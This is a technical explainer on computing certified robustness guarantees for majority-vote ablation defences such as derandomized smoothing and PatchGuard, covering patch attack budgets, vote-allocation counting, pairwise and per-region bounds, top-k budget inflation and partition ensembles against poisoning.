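# Computing certified robustness guarantees for majority-vote ablation defences

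## How majority-vote ablation defences work and what a certificate promises

A majority-vote ablation defence is a classifier built so that an attacker who controls a small part of the input or training data controls only a limited number of votes. The classifier makes many separate predictions, each from a different fragment of the image or the data, and returns the label with the most votes. Tampering in one place affects only some of the fragments, so for many inputs the defender can prove that no tampering up to a stated size will change the answer. This proof is called a robustness certificate. Given the votes, finding a certificate is a counting problem in which the defender must show that the result would stay the same whichever labels the attacker assigned to the votes under their control.

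### Patch attacks

The defence was first developed against patch attacks on image classifiers. A patch attacker may arbitrarily change every pixel inside one small region of an image, but none outside it. The region represents a physical object, such as the adversarial glasses, stickers, graffiti and clothing mentioned in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021). *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two product photographs on which a patch misled the image search of the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com. The correct product fell to second place in one case and out of the top two in the other.

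The defender knows the size of the patch region, usually an m × m pixel square, but not its position or contents. The attacker can turn a clean image x into any image of the form x′ = (J − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x″. Here P is a grid with ones inside the patch region and zeros elsewhere, J is a grid of ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and x″ can be any image.

Defences tested only against known attacks failed against new ones. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) report that the best practical defence of the time against 42-pixel patches on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell to 14% accuracy under a new attack. They proposed derandomized smoothing, a defence that comes with a proof. It adapts an older defence against attackers who alter scattered pixels, in which a model classifies copies of the image that each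 show only a few random pixels. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the best setting kept 45 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, so the older method had to sample copies at random, and sampled votes need statistical certificates. Because a patch is one connected square, Levine and Feizi used connected fragments of the image, which are enough to defend against it. There are few enough of these to classify every one, which removes the sampling error.

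In early results, Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images (32 × 32 pixels, ten classes) against 5 × 5 patches. An earlier certified defence by Chiang and colleagues, which tracked the possible range of every value through the network, had certified 30.3%. The earlier method did better on handwritten digits, 60.4% to 52.4%, but it did not scale to ImageNet, where derandomized smoothing certified 13.9% of images against 42-pixel patches.

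### From one image to a ranking of labels

The defender first makes ablated copies of the image, in which a null value replaces everything outside a chosen region. In column ablation, the region is a vertical band s pixels wide. The band can start at any column and wraps round from the right edge to the left, so an image w pixels wide has w ablated copies, or 224 for an ImageNet image at the usual width of 224 pixels.

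The defender then uses a model trained on ablated images to classify each copy separately. The model applied to one copy is called a voter, and the label it predicts is its vote. The defender ranks the labels by their vote totals, and the top label is the prediction. An application that shows several guesses, such as a photo search, takes the top k labels.

In Levine and Feizi's original version, each copy voted for every label whose score passed a threshold, so it could vote for several labels or for none. Salman and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues in their 2025 paper, give each copy exactly one vote. This affects the counting because an attacker who controlled a copy could make it vote for every rival label at once under the original rule, but for only one under the one-vote rule.

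Most of the computing time goes into collecting the votes, because the certifier works from the recorded votes without running the model again. Column ablation needs 224 passes through the model, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. Salman and colleagues measured 149.5 seconds for a batch of 1,024 ImageNet images with a standard convolutional network (ResNet-50) as the voter, against 0.67 seconds for the same network undefended. They reduced the time by switching to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small tiles and can skip the tiles that ablation has blanked out. A small transformer took 14 seconds. The switch also raised accuracy, because transformers handle mostly empty images better. Against 32-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of an ImageNet picture, the share of certified images rose from 14.0% for the original defence to 38.3% for a larger transformer.

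### The attack budget

How many votes can one patch reach? Suppose the patch covers columns a to a + m − 1, and an ablated copy shows columns j to j + s − 1. The two overlap when the band starts no later than the patch ends, and ends no earlier than the patch starts. So j must lie between a − s + 1 and a + m − 1, a range that holds m + s − 1 whole numbers. Because the bands wrap round, the count is the same wherever the patch sits. The attack budget, the largest number of votes the attacker can control, is therefore

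Δ = m + s − 1.

Zhou and colleagues use bands 19 pixels wide on 224-pixel images in their 2025 experiments. A 32-pixel patch can then affect Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 votes, or 22% of the total. A 96-pixel patch can affect Δ = 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 votes, slightly more than half. Even if all 224 copies vote for the right label, only 110 of those votes are safe from the larger patch, and the other 114 could go to a rival label. A certifier that assumes the attacker controls all 114 therefore cannot guarantee that the right label wins.

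Block ablation keeps a square of side s instead of a band. The same argument applies to rows and columns independently, so the budget is Δ = (m + s − 1)² out of h × w copies, for an image h pixels high. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses columns 4 pixels wide and blocks 12 pixels wide on CIFAR-10. With a 5 × 5 patch, the attacker reaches 8 of 32 votes under column ablation and 256 of 1,024 under block ablation, a quarter in both cases. Column ablation needs far fewer passes through the model, and Levine and Feizi found that it also certified more images.

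With a wider band, each vote draws on more of the image, but the budget (the number of votes a patch can affect) rises. On ImageNet, widening the band can improve ordinary accuracy while barely changing the share of certified images. When Salman and colleagues widened it from 19 to 37 pixels, the budget for a 32-pixel patch rose from 50 to 68. Ordinary accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, and the share of certified images fell only from 38.3% to 38.2%. On CIFAR-10, they found a steep trade-off.

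The budget rests on the free-vote assumption, which is that the attacker can choose the model's label for every copy the patch touches. A patch that covers only a corner of one band may not be able to make the model answer "dog", but the certifier does not examine the model to check. The assumption can therefore make a certificate too cautious, but not false.

### Clean votes and ties

In an example from the 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, a defender makes 17 ablated copies of a picture of a panda. Nine vote Panda, four vote Dog and four vote Cat. Any patch of the assumed size reaches at most three copies, so Δ = 3, and a patch at one position reaches three copies that all voted Panda.

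For a given patch region, the clean votes are those from copies the region does not touch, so an attack inside the region cannot change them. Here they are Panda 6, Dog 4 and Cat 4. Every possible result of the attack is these clean votes plus three more that the attacker assigns. If all three go to Dog, Dog beats Panda 7 to 6. It is less obvious whether three votes can push Panda down to third place.

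The answer also depends on how ties are broken. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the smaller index, a fixed rule that a certifier can take into account. Zhou and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, assume that the rule may be unknown and place the true label behind every label that ties with it. Under this cautious convention, Dog needs only two extra votes, since 6 to 6 already counts as a loss for Panda. The convention is safe whatever rule the classifier uses, but it occasionally rules out a certificate that an exact treatment of ties would allow. From here on, ties count against the true label unless a method fixes its own tie-breaking rule.

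### What a certificate guarantees

A top-1 certificate for an image guarantees that the true label stays in first place under every permitted attack, wherever the patch region is placed. A top-k certificate guarantees that the true label stays among the k labels with the most votes. An image with a top-2 certificate also has a top-3 certificate, but the reverse need not hold. The guarantee covers permitted attacks not yet invented, because it depends on how many votes a permitted attack can change, regardless of how the attack changes them.

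Researchers compare defences by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when there is no attack. For top-k predictions, a classification is correct if the true label is among the first k. Images that are classified correctly but not certified account for the gap between the two figures. Such an image may be open to attack, or it may be safe even though the certifier cannot prove it. A better certifier can therefore raise certified accuracy without any change to the model or its votes.

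The guarantee also holds only for patches up to the assumed size, normally for a single patch, and it starts from a clean image whose true label the tester knows. In use, however, an image may arrive with a patch already on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to handle this. If the certifier shows that no further single patch could change the answer for the image as received, the clean original must get the same answer, because it differs from that image by a single patch. Vote-based defences can issue this kind of certificate, but they lose clean accuracy on hard datasets. Masking defences, which cover possible patch positions with masks and look for agreement among the results, keep more clean accuracy, but earlier versions could not certify an image that an attacker had successfully patched. MRCert is a masking method designed to certify such images, and it reached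 35.1% certified accuracy on them on ImageNet for 16-pixel patches. However, masking methods give no top-k certificates because they need full agreement on one label.

### The same vote over training data and features

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) applies the idea to fragments of a training set instead of fragments of an image. It defends against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The method divides the training examples into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every new input. Such a set of models is a partition ensemble, and each model is a voter. Levine and Feizi point out that each model "ablates" most of the training set, much as a column copy blanks out most of an image.

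A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to its part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. The number must depend on the example alone, because if it depended on the order or size of the dataset, one inserted example could move many others into new parts, affecting many models. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds and sorted data, so that an unchanged part always yields the same model. Inserting or deleting one example then affects at most one model. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it may affect two.

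The number of parts plays a similar role to the band width. With more parts, each change affects a smaller share of the votes, but each model learns from less data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, single models averaged 56% accuracy and the vote reached 70%; with 250 parts, the figures were 35% and 56%. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extend the scheme to any objects, such as the links in a network, provided that changing one object cannot move another to a different part. They also show that the scheme fails when each part contains too little data. Splitting the labels of Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset, into 281 parts leaves each model about four labelled examples for a task with seven classes.

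*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents Feature Partition Aggregation, which divides the features among the models, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation divides the examples. Each model receives every example but only some of its features, in both training and prediction. The paper's motivating case is a sensor network in which an attacker has taken over one sensor. That attacker can corrupt every example, which would defeat Deep Partition Aggregation, but can affect only the one model that uses the sensor. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 ensembles has 115 models, each using about nine pixels spaced regularly across the image.

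The standard certificate here also assumes that flipping a single training label is enough to change a model's prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the certificate's key worst-case assumption.

The voting is thus the same in all three designs, but they differ in which votes an attacker can choose to change. A patch's position determines which votes it reaches. The patch's height makes no difference to column ablation, so a certifier only has to check the sets of votes reached from each horizontal position, and a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image has 193 of these. Some of the votes in a set may already be for rival labels, and the attacker gains less from them. An attacker who changes the training data is not restricted to neighbouring votes, since each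 change may fall in a different part of the data. With five changes and 250 models, this attacker has about 7.8 billion sets of five voters to choose from, and will prefer models that now vote for the true label, because changing such a vote takes one from the true label and gives one to a rival. A certificate for a partition ensemble therefore has to allow for the attacker's best choice of voters as well as the best use of their votes.

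## Why checking every distribution of the attacker's votes is infeasible

The most direct way to establish a certificate would be to try every permitted attack and check whether the true label ever leaves the top k, but there are too many possible images to test. A 32 × 32 patch in a colour image contains 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so the attacker can choose among 256³⁰⁷² patches at a single position, a number with about 7,400 digits. In their work on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues call computing the full set of patched images intractable. In a voting defence, however, a patch can change the answer only by changing votes, and there are far fewer possible vote counts than patches, so a certifier could try to check the vote counts instead.

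### The exact check

Take one patch region P. Write y₀ for the true label and a(y) for the clean vote of label y. A vote allocation gives each label y some number d(y) of the attacker's votes. The d(y) are whole numbers, none below zero, and they add up to the attack budget Δ. Label y then finishes with a(y) + d(y) votes. The image earns a top-k certificate if this condition holds:

For every patch region P and every vote allocation d, fewer than k rival labels y have a(y) + d(y) ≥ a(y₀) + d(y₀).

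The comparison uses ≥ because ties count against the true label. The clean votes depend on P, so the certifier has to recount them for each region.

Under column ablation, every patch position reaches exactly Δ copies and each copy always casts one vote, so the certifier only needs to consider allocations of all Δ votes. It can also ignore allocations that leave any of these votes with the true label, because moving such a vote to a rival can never improve the true label's rank. Therefore, in the worst case, all Δ votes go to the |Y| − 1 rivals, where |Y| is the number of labels.

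### Counting the allocations

The ranking depends only on the vote totals, so it doesn't matter which copy casts which vote. With three copies and two rivals, there are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the three predictions, but "Dog, Dog, Cat" and "Cat, Dog, Dog" give the same totals.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) count the distinct results with a standard argument known as balls and bars. Draw the attacker's votes as a row of balls, and insert bars to separate one rival's share from the next. Two votes for Dog and one for Cat look like this: ● ● | ●. Since |Y| − 1 rivals need |Y| − 2 bars, the row contains Δ + |Y| − 2 symbols, and choosing which of them are bars determines the allocation. The number of allocations is therefore

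C(Δ + |Y| − 2, |Y| − 2),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n.

In the panda example, the clean votes are Panda 6, Dog 4 and Cat 4, and the attacker has three votes. The formula gives C(3 + 3 − 2, 3 − 2) = C(4, 1) = 4 allocations:

| Extra votes for Dog | Extra votes for Cat | Panda | Dog | Cat | Panda's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 2nd |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2nd |
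| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2nd |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2nd |

Panda comes second every time, in two cases because of the tie rule. At this patch position, the attacker can take first place from Panda but cannot push it down to third.

For ImageNet, with 1,000 labels and a 32-pixel patch that reaches 50 votes, the same formula gives

C(1048, 998) = C(1048, 50) = (1048 × 1047 × … × 999) / 50! ≈ (3.18 × 10¹⁵⁰) / (3.04 × 10⁶⁴) ≈ 10⁸⁶.

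A computer that checked 10¹⁸ allocations per second would need about 10⁶⁸ seconds for one patch region, while the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The check would have to be repeated for each of the image's 193 horizontal patch positions.

The count depends on the number of labels as well as the budget. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier CIFAR-10 example and for settings from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 experiments on ImageNet and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset.

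| Setting | Labels | Budget Δ | Allocations per patch region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5-pixel patch, column ablation | 10 | 8 | 12,870 |
| CIFAR-10, 5-pixel patch, block ablation | 10 | 256 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| GTSRB, 35-pixel patch, column ablation | 43 | 53 | about 8 × 10²⁶ |
| ImageNet, 32-pixel patch, column ablation | 1,000 | 50 | about 10⁸⁶ |
| ImageNet, 96-pixel patch, column ablation | 1,000 | 114 | about 2 × 10¹⁵⁸ |

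GTSRB and the smaller ImageNet patch have almost the same budget, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from ImageNet's extra labels. Column ablation on CIFAR-10 is small enough to check in full, because 28 horizontal positions with 12,870 allocations each make about 360,000 cases per image. Exhaustive checking is thus infeasible only with many labels or a large budget, and on small problems it can be used to test a faster certifier.

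### Many cases do not make a hard problem

Even among 10⁸⁶ allocations, the worst one may be easy to find. For a top-1 certificate, the attacker needs only one rival to catch up with the true label, so the best allocation gives all 50 votes to the rival with the most clean votes. If that allocation fails, every other one does too, so one comparison is enough to check that patch region.

The panda example also has a shortcut that covers every patch position at once. Nine copies voted Panda and a patch reaches at most three, so Panda always keeps at least six votes. Dog and Cat would each need at least six votes to push Panda into third place, which would bring the total to at least 18, but there are only 17 copies. For larger top-k problems, the least-cost method sorts the clean votes to find how the attacker can displace the true label by changing the fewest votes.

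A problem is easy, in the technical sense, if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one shows how to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one, since a large number of cases does not prove that a problem is NP-hard.

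Research on elections shows that a small change can turn an easy problem into a hard one. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) studies a briber who may change a limited number of votes and wants a chosen candidate to win. When the candidate with the most votes wins and all voters are alike, a simple procedure works. While the chosen candidate is behind, the briber picks any current winner and switches one of that winner's voters to the chosen candidate. This needs at most one bribe per voter, however many combinations of bribes exist.

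The bribery problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) when votes have different weights and voters charge different prices, even with only two candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn each number into a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. All the voters support the opponent, and the briber's budget is half the total. A tie counts as a win, so the chosen candidate needs half the total weight, and the briber can afford at most half. Bribery therefore succeeds exactly when some group of voters has weights that add up to half the total, which is the partition problem. The problem is easy if only the weights or only the prices differ.

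Neither complication arises for a patch attacker, because the votes all have equal weight and the patch region determines which ones the attacker gets. The patch attacker's aim is also different, since it is enough for any k rivals to overtake the true label. A result in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) is a closer match. It covers elections in which the k candidates with the most first-choice votes all win. The algorithm there decides whether a given number of swaps between neighbouring names on the voters' rankings can change the set of winners. It tries each pair of a winner to weaken and a loser to promote, along with the numbers of votes to move between them, and then picks the voters who need the fewest swaps. It runs in polynomial time because it tries vote totals instead of listing combinations of individual voters.

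A problem written as an integer program, a search for the best whole-number solution under a set of constraints, may still have a fast solution. Mohgaonkar and colleagues set up such a program for attacks on the training labels of a partition ensemble. In the worst case, solving it directly takes on the order of 2 to the power N × K steps for N models and K labels, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for 50 models and ten labels. They then prove that a simpler problem has the same answer, and solve it in a number of steps that grows with N² for each label. Some certification problems are provably NP-hard, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note for ensembles whose models share features, but the 10⁸⁶ possible allocations in the basic patch problem do not make it hard.

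### Two meanings of "exact"

If a certifier could run the exact check above, it would certify an image if and only if no vote allocation within the budget succeeds. The check would be exact under the free-vote assumption, but not necessarily for the network, where exactness would mean certifying an image if and only if no actual patch succeeds.

The difference matters because a real patch may be unable to produce every allocation. In the ImageNet setting, each copy shows a band 19 pixels wide and 224 high, or 4,256 pixels. A copy whose band only just overlaps the patch contains one column of it, which is 32 pixels, or less than 1% of the band. Even the most exposed copy has only 608 patch pixels, about 14%. The free-vote assumption nevertheless lets the attacker choose any of the 1,000 labels for each of the 50 copies. It also treats the copies as independent, although neighbouring bands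 overlap and show many of the same patch pixels. The attacker must use a single pattern for all the copies, and a pattern that gets one copy classified as "dog" may get the next classified as "cat".

This makes the check sound but sometimes pessimistic. Every real patch produces some vote allocation, so if no allocation succeeds, no patch can. But an allocation may succeed even though no patch can produce it. In the panda example, suppose one of the three copies under the patch would vote Panda whatever the patch looked like. Panda would then have at least seven votes and Dog and Cat at most six each, so Panda would always stay first. The exact check would still not give a top-1 certificate, because it includes allocations in which all three votes go to rivals.

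In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) also explicitly assume, for models trained on different samples of a dataset, that the attacker fully controls a model once any of its training data changes. They make this assumption because their certificate ignores the model's architecture. They describe their bound on how much poisoning such a system can tolerate as tight given only the training subsets and the models' predictions.

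A similar argument applies to patches. Suppose some allocation of the attacker's votes displaces the true label. A model could cast the recorded votes on the clean copies and the votes in that allocation on the tampered ones. The recorded votes alone cannot distinguish this model from the real one, so a sound certifier that has only those votes cannot issue the certificate. Therefore, no sound certifier that relies on the votes alone can do better than the exact check.

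Doing better requires examining the network itself. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) call a verification method complete if it fails to give a certificate only when a successful attack exists. Complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete. For the standard type of network they consider, the worst-case running time of complete methods doubles with each added neuron, and they list CIFAR-10 as the largest benchmark these methods had reached. Verification tools have continued to develop, and an annual competition compares their scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The voter in the ImageNet experiments of Zhou and colleagues has 86.6 million parameters, and an exact answer would have to cover all 50 affected copies together.

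Real attacks put an upper limit on how pessimistic a certificate can be. Levine and Feizi attacked their own defence on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 80 random starting patterns and 150 steps of improvement from each. Accuracy under attack never fell below the certified accuracy, as soundness requires. Images that survived the attack without a certificate may be safe, or a stronger attack might succeed on them. Because votes change in jumps and give no useful gradient, Levine and Feizi computed their patches on a version of the model with continuous scores.

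Levine and Feizi also call their certificate exact, but they mean that it counts the votes of all the ablated copies rather than estimating them from a sample. A certifier can use exact vote counts and still not be exact under the free-vote assumption.

### Soundness, tightness and running time

A certifier must be sound, meaning that it never certifies a vulnerable image, because one false certificate undermines the guarantee for every image. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a certifier that rejects every image is sound. When the votes come from random samples, the guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues call a method probabilistic if it may certify a vulnerable input with some small probability chosen in advance.

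A certifier is tighter when it fails to certify fewer safe images. The exact check is the natural standard for certifiers that use only votes. If an image passes the exact check but fails a faster test, the faster test caused the loss. If an image fails the exact check even though no real patch can change its label, the free-vote assumption caused the loss, and better counting cannot recover it.

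A certifier is usable only if it runs fast enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes early network verifiers that were sound and complete but might not finish in a reasonable time, and later ones that gave up completeness to handle larger networks. Counting votes is much faster. Once the votes had been collected, the least-cost certifier of Zhou and colleagues took 1,048 seconds to analyse all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 0.02 seconds each.

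Comparing the tightness of two certifiers requires running them on the same votes, because a better voter also raises certified accuracy. PatchGuard, an earlier voting defence, originally certified 26.0% of ImageNet images for top-1 predictions against patches covering 2% of the image. When Zhou and colleagues reimplemented it with a vision transformer as the voter, it certified 43.5%.

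## Bounding the true label against one rival at a time

Most certifiers for patch attacks compare the fewest votes the true label could end with to the most votes one rival could end with. This comparison, called a pairwise bound, ignores how the attacker's votes divide among the labels. On ImageNet, a certifier needs at most 999 pairwise bounds for each patch region, whereas a 32-pixel patch allows about 10⁸⁶ vote allocations. The bound has two forms, only one of which uses the position of the patch.

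### One margin for every position

Let v(y) be the number of votes label y receives on the image before any attack. A patch reaches at most Δ copies. In the worst case all of them had voted for the true label y₀, and the attacker moves every one to the same rival y. The true label falls to v(y₀) − Δ and the rival rises to v(y) + Δ. The image therefore has a top-1 certificate if

v(y₀) > v(y) + 2Δ for every rival y.

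This is the global margin rule, which Levine and Feizi proved for derandomized smoothing and Salman and colleagues kept for smoothed vision transformers. Because Levine and Feizi break ties by label index, their version requires a lead of at least 2Δ, or at least 2Δ + 1 if the rival has the smaller index.

Only the strongest rival matters here, so the certifier needs just two vote totals per image, not a record of which copy cast which vote. But the required lead is large. Against a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, where Δ is 50, the true label must lead by more than 100 votes out of 224.

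The margin also explains an odd result for a faster version of the defence, in which Salman and colleagues used only every tenth band. Certified accuracy was 36.9% for both a 23-pixel patch and a 32-pixel patch, although they cover about 1% and 2% of the image. In this version a patch reaches at most (m + s − 1)/10 copies, rounded up, which is 5 for both patches (from 41/10 and 50/10). With all the bands, certified accuracy was 43.8% for the smaller patch and 38.3% for the larger one. Skipping bands therefore lowered it by 6.9 percentage points for the smaller patch and 1.4 for the larger, because rounding raised the smaller patch's maximum from 4.1 copies to 5.

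### One check for each position

The 2Δ margin assumes that every copy under the patch had voted for the true label. The certifier can see whether that is so, because it knows how each copy voted. For a given patch region P, let a(y) again be the clean vote of label y. The per-region rule gives a top-1 certificate if

a(y₀) > a(y) + Δ for every patch region P and every rival y.

The left side is the true label's lowest possible vote with the patch at P, and the right side is the rival's highest.

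To compare the two rules, let b(y) be the number of copies under the patch that vote for y before the attack, so that a(y) = v(y) − b(y). The per-region rule then becomes

v(y₀) − v(y) > Δ + b(y₀) − b(y).

Each copy under the patch adds 2 to the right side if it voted for the true label, 1 if it voted for some third label, and 0 if it already voted for y. The total is at most 2Δ, so every image that passes the global margin rule also passes the per-region rule, but an image can pass the per-region rule without passing the global one.

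*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eleven copies in a row. Their votes are C C W C C W C C W C C, where C is a correct vote and W a wrong one, and the attacker controls three neighbouring copies. The correct label leads 8 to 3. This margin of 5 is less than 2 × 3, so the global margin rule gives no certificate. But any three neighbours include two correct votes and one wrong one, so the worst attack leaves the correct label ahead 6 to 5, and the per-region rule certifies the image. The example depends on the row having two ends. If the copies wrapped round, a patch could reach the last two and the first, all of them correct, and the attacker would win 6 to 5.

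Several defences use this rule or a close relative of it. BagNet is a convolutional network in which each local output depends on only a small square of the image, so a patch can affect only some of the outputs. Each output scores every label, and the network adds up the scores. Clipped BagNet first maps each score into the range −1 to 1. According to Xiang and colleagues, it certifies an image if the predicted label leads by more than 2q on the outputs the patch cannot affect, where q is the number it can affect. The factor is 2 because a corrupted output can contribute −1 to the true label and +1 to a rival, whereas a corrupted vote makes a difference of only 1. BagCert, a later method, takes a majority vote over a modified BagNet. Zhou and colleagues (2025) group it with Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard as methods that use the per-region bounds.

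The extra loop over patch regions takes little compute. When a patch moves one column to the right under column ablation, it reaches one new copy and no longer reaches another, so the certifier updates two clean votes and finds the strongest rival again. A 32-pixel patch on ImageNet has 193 positions with 999 comparisons each, or about 193,000 comparisons per image, which is negligible beside the 224 passes through the model. Under block ablation, the patch's vertical position matters too, so a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 28 × 28 = 784 positions to check.

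The per-region rule brings a modest but consistent gain. With the global margin rule, Salman and colleagues certified 43.8%, 38.3% and 34.3% of ImageNet images against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. With the per-region rule and a transformer of the same size, Zhou and colleagues certified 46.1%, 41.0% and 37.0%. The two groups trained their models separately, and Zhou and colleagues' model was also one point more accurate on clean images (70.3% against 69.3%), so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

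### Why the per-region rule is exact for first place

For top-1 certificates, the attacker needs only one rival label to beat the true label, so the per-region rule is exact under the free-vote assumption. The proof has two directions, both for a fixed patch region that reaches exactly Δ copies.

Suppose first that the rule fails, so that some rival y has a(y) + Δ ≥ a(y₀). The attacker gives all Δ votes to y and none to the true label. The rival then ties or beats the true label, and a tie counts as a loss for the true label, so the attack succeeds.

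Suppose some vote allocation d succeeds. Then at least one rival y has a(y) + d(y) ≥ a(y₀) + d(y₀). Since d(y) is at most Δ and d(y₀) is at least zero, we have a(y) + Δ ≥ a(y₀), so the rule fails for y.

An attack is therefore possible exactly when the rule fails for some region and some rival. Some patch positions may reach fewer than Δ copies, for example when the defender skips bands. To keep the test exact, the certifier must then use the number of copies reached at each position.

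Better counting therefore cannot raise top-1 certified accuracy for a plain vote. In agreement with this, the 2025 experiments of Zhou and colleagues found that their least-cost method, which counts the attacker's votes differently, had the same top-1 certified accuracy as the per-region rule in every setting they tested.

### Top-k certificates and the inflated budget

The rule extends to top-k certificates by counting the rivals that could catch up. An image has a top-k certificate if, for every patch region,

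the number of rivals y with a(y) + Δ ≥ a(y₀) is less than k.

Zhou and colleagues credit this theorem to the Clipped BagNet paper, and PatchGuard uses the same count with its own bounds. The test is sound. If an attack pushes the true label out of the top k, at least k rivals have at least as many votes as it does. Each of these rivals gained at most Δ votes, so the test counts them all.

The reverse direction holds for first place but fails from k = 2 onwards. Δ votes may be enough to lift any one of several rivals above the true label, but not all of them at once. In the panda example, Dog and Cat could each reach 7 votes against Panda's 6, so the test counts two rivals and certifies Panda only for k = 3. That guarantee is trivial with only three labels, although the list of allocations showed that Panda never falls below second place.

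The test in effect lets the attacker use the same Δ votes again for each rival, which Zhou and colleagues call an inflation of the attack budget. The attacker appears to have 2Δ votes with three labels and 999Δ with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 50, so the attacker appears to have 999 × 50 = 49,950 votes, although only 224 are cast.

The error grows with k. Suppose k rivals each trail the true label by g clean votes and all other labels are far behind. The test fails to certify the true label in the top k whenever g ≤ Δ, but the attacker can lift all k rivals above the true label only if kg ≤ Δ. For example, if five rivals each trail by 20 votes and Δ is 50, the attacker can lift only two of them, so the true label stays in the top three. The test counts all five, so the smallest k it can certify is 6.

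The inflation appears only when each copy casts a single vote. Levine and Feizi's original rule lets one copy vote for several labels, so every rival could gain Δ votes at once, and the top-k test is exact under the free-vote assumption.

### The patch size at which the test must fail

The inflated budget puts a hard limit on the size of patch that the test can handle. Take the most favourable image possible, one for which all 224 copies vote for the true label. A patch reaches Δ of them, which leaves the true label with 224 − Δ clean votes and every rival with none. Each rival passes the test when

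0 + Δ ≥ 224 − Δ, that is, when Δ ≥ 112.

With bands 19 pixels wide, Δ = m + 18, so this happens from m = 94 pixels, when the patch covers about 18% of the picture. The same holds for every other image, because the true label can have at most 224 − Δ clean votes and a rival can't have fewer than zero. From this size, the test counts all 999 rivals and can certify only k = 1,000. In general, the threshold is m = w/2 − s + 1 for an image of even width w and bands of width s, so wider bands lower it. With 37-pixel bands, it would be 76 pixels.

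The guarantee for a unanimous image declines abruptly. At 93 pixels, Δ is 111 and the true label keeps 113 clean votes, enough for a top-1 certificate. At 94 pixels, the smallest certifiable k rises from 1 to 1,000.

The top-1 certificate should fail at that point, since an attacker who controls half the votes can draw level with any label, but the certificates for larger k fail because of a flaw in the test. At 96 pixels, lifting one rival level takes 110 of the attacker's 114 votes, and the remaining four are far too few to lift a second. For all 2,365 unanimous images that Zhou and colleagues found in the ImageNet validation set, the pairwise test gave k = 1,000 at this patch size, while the least-cost method certified k = 2.

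For most images, the guarantee weakens much earlier. Zhou and colleagues measured the smallest k that the test could certify for each ImageNet image, and the mean was 333 even for 16-pixel patches. The median had reached 1,000 by 48 pixels, and k was 1,000 for every image at 96 pixels.

The mean is as high as 333, for a patch that covers half a percent of the picture, because of how the test treats labels without votes. Most of the 1,000 labels receive no votes on a typical image. Any such label passes the test once Δ reaches the true label's clean vote, and all 999 rivals then pass. The smallest k is therefore either fairly low, limited by the number of labels with some votes, or exactly 1,000. If most of the other images needed only a small k, a mean of 333 implies that roughly a third of the images had no useful certificate. For example, the test certified one photograph of a marmot for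 k = 1 at 16 pixels, but only for k = 1,000 at 48.

### PatchGuard's masking

In PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues improved top-1 certificates by changing how the classifier counts votes. An attacker whose patch reaches only a few neighbouring copies must concentrate votes for the wrong label there, so PatchGuard removes such concentrations. For each label, it slides a window across the row of copies, finds the position with the most votes for that label, and deletes those votes from the label's total. The window is as wide as the number of neighbouring copies the patch can reach. PatchGuard then predicts the label with the largest remaining total.

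The attack cannot raise a rival's final total above its clean vote count. Suppose rival y has a(y) clean votes and the attacker adds e more inside the patch. One possible window covers exactly the copies under the patch and contains e votes for y. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most votes for y, which has at least e, so y's final total is at most a(y) + e − e = a(y).

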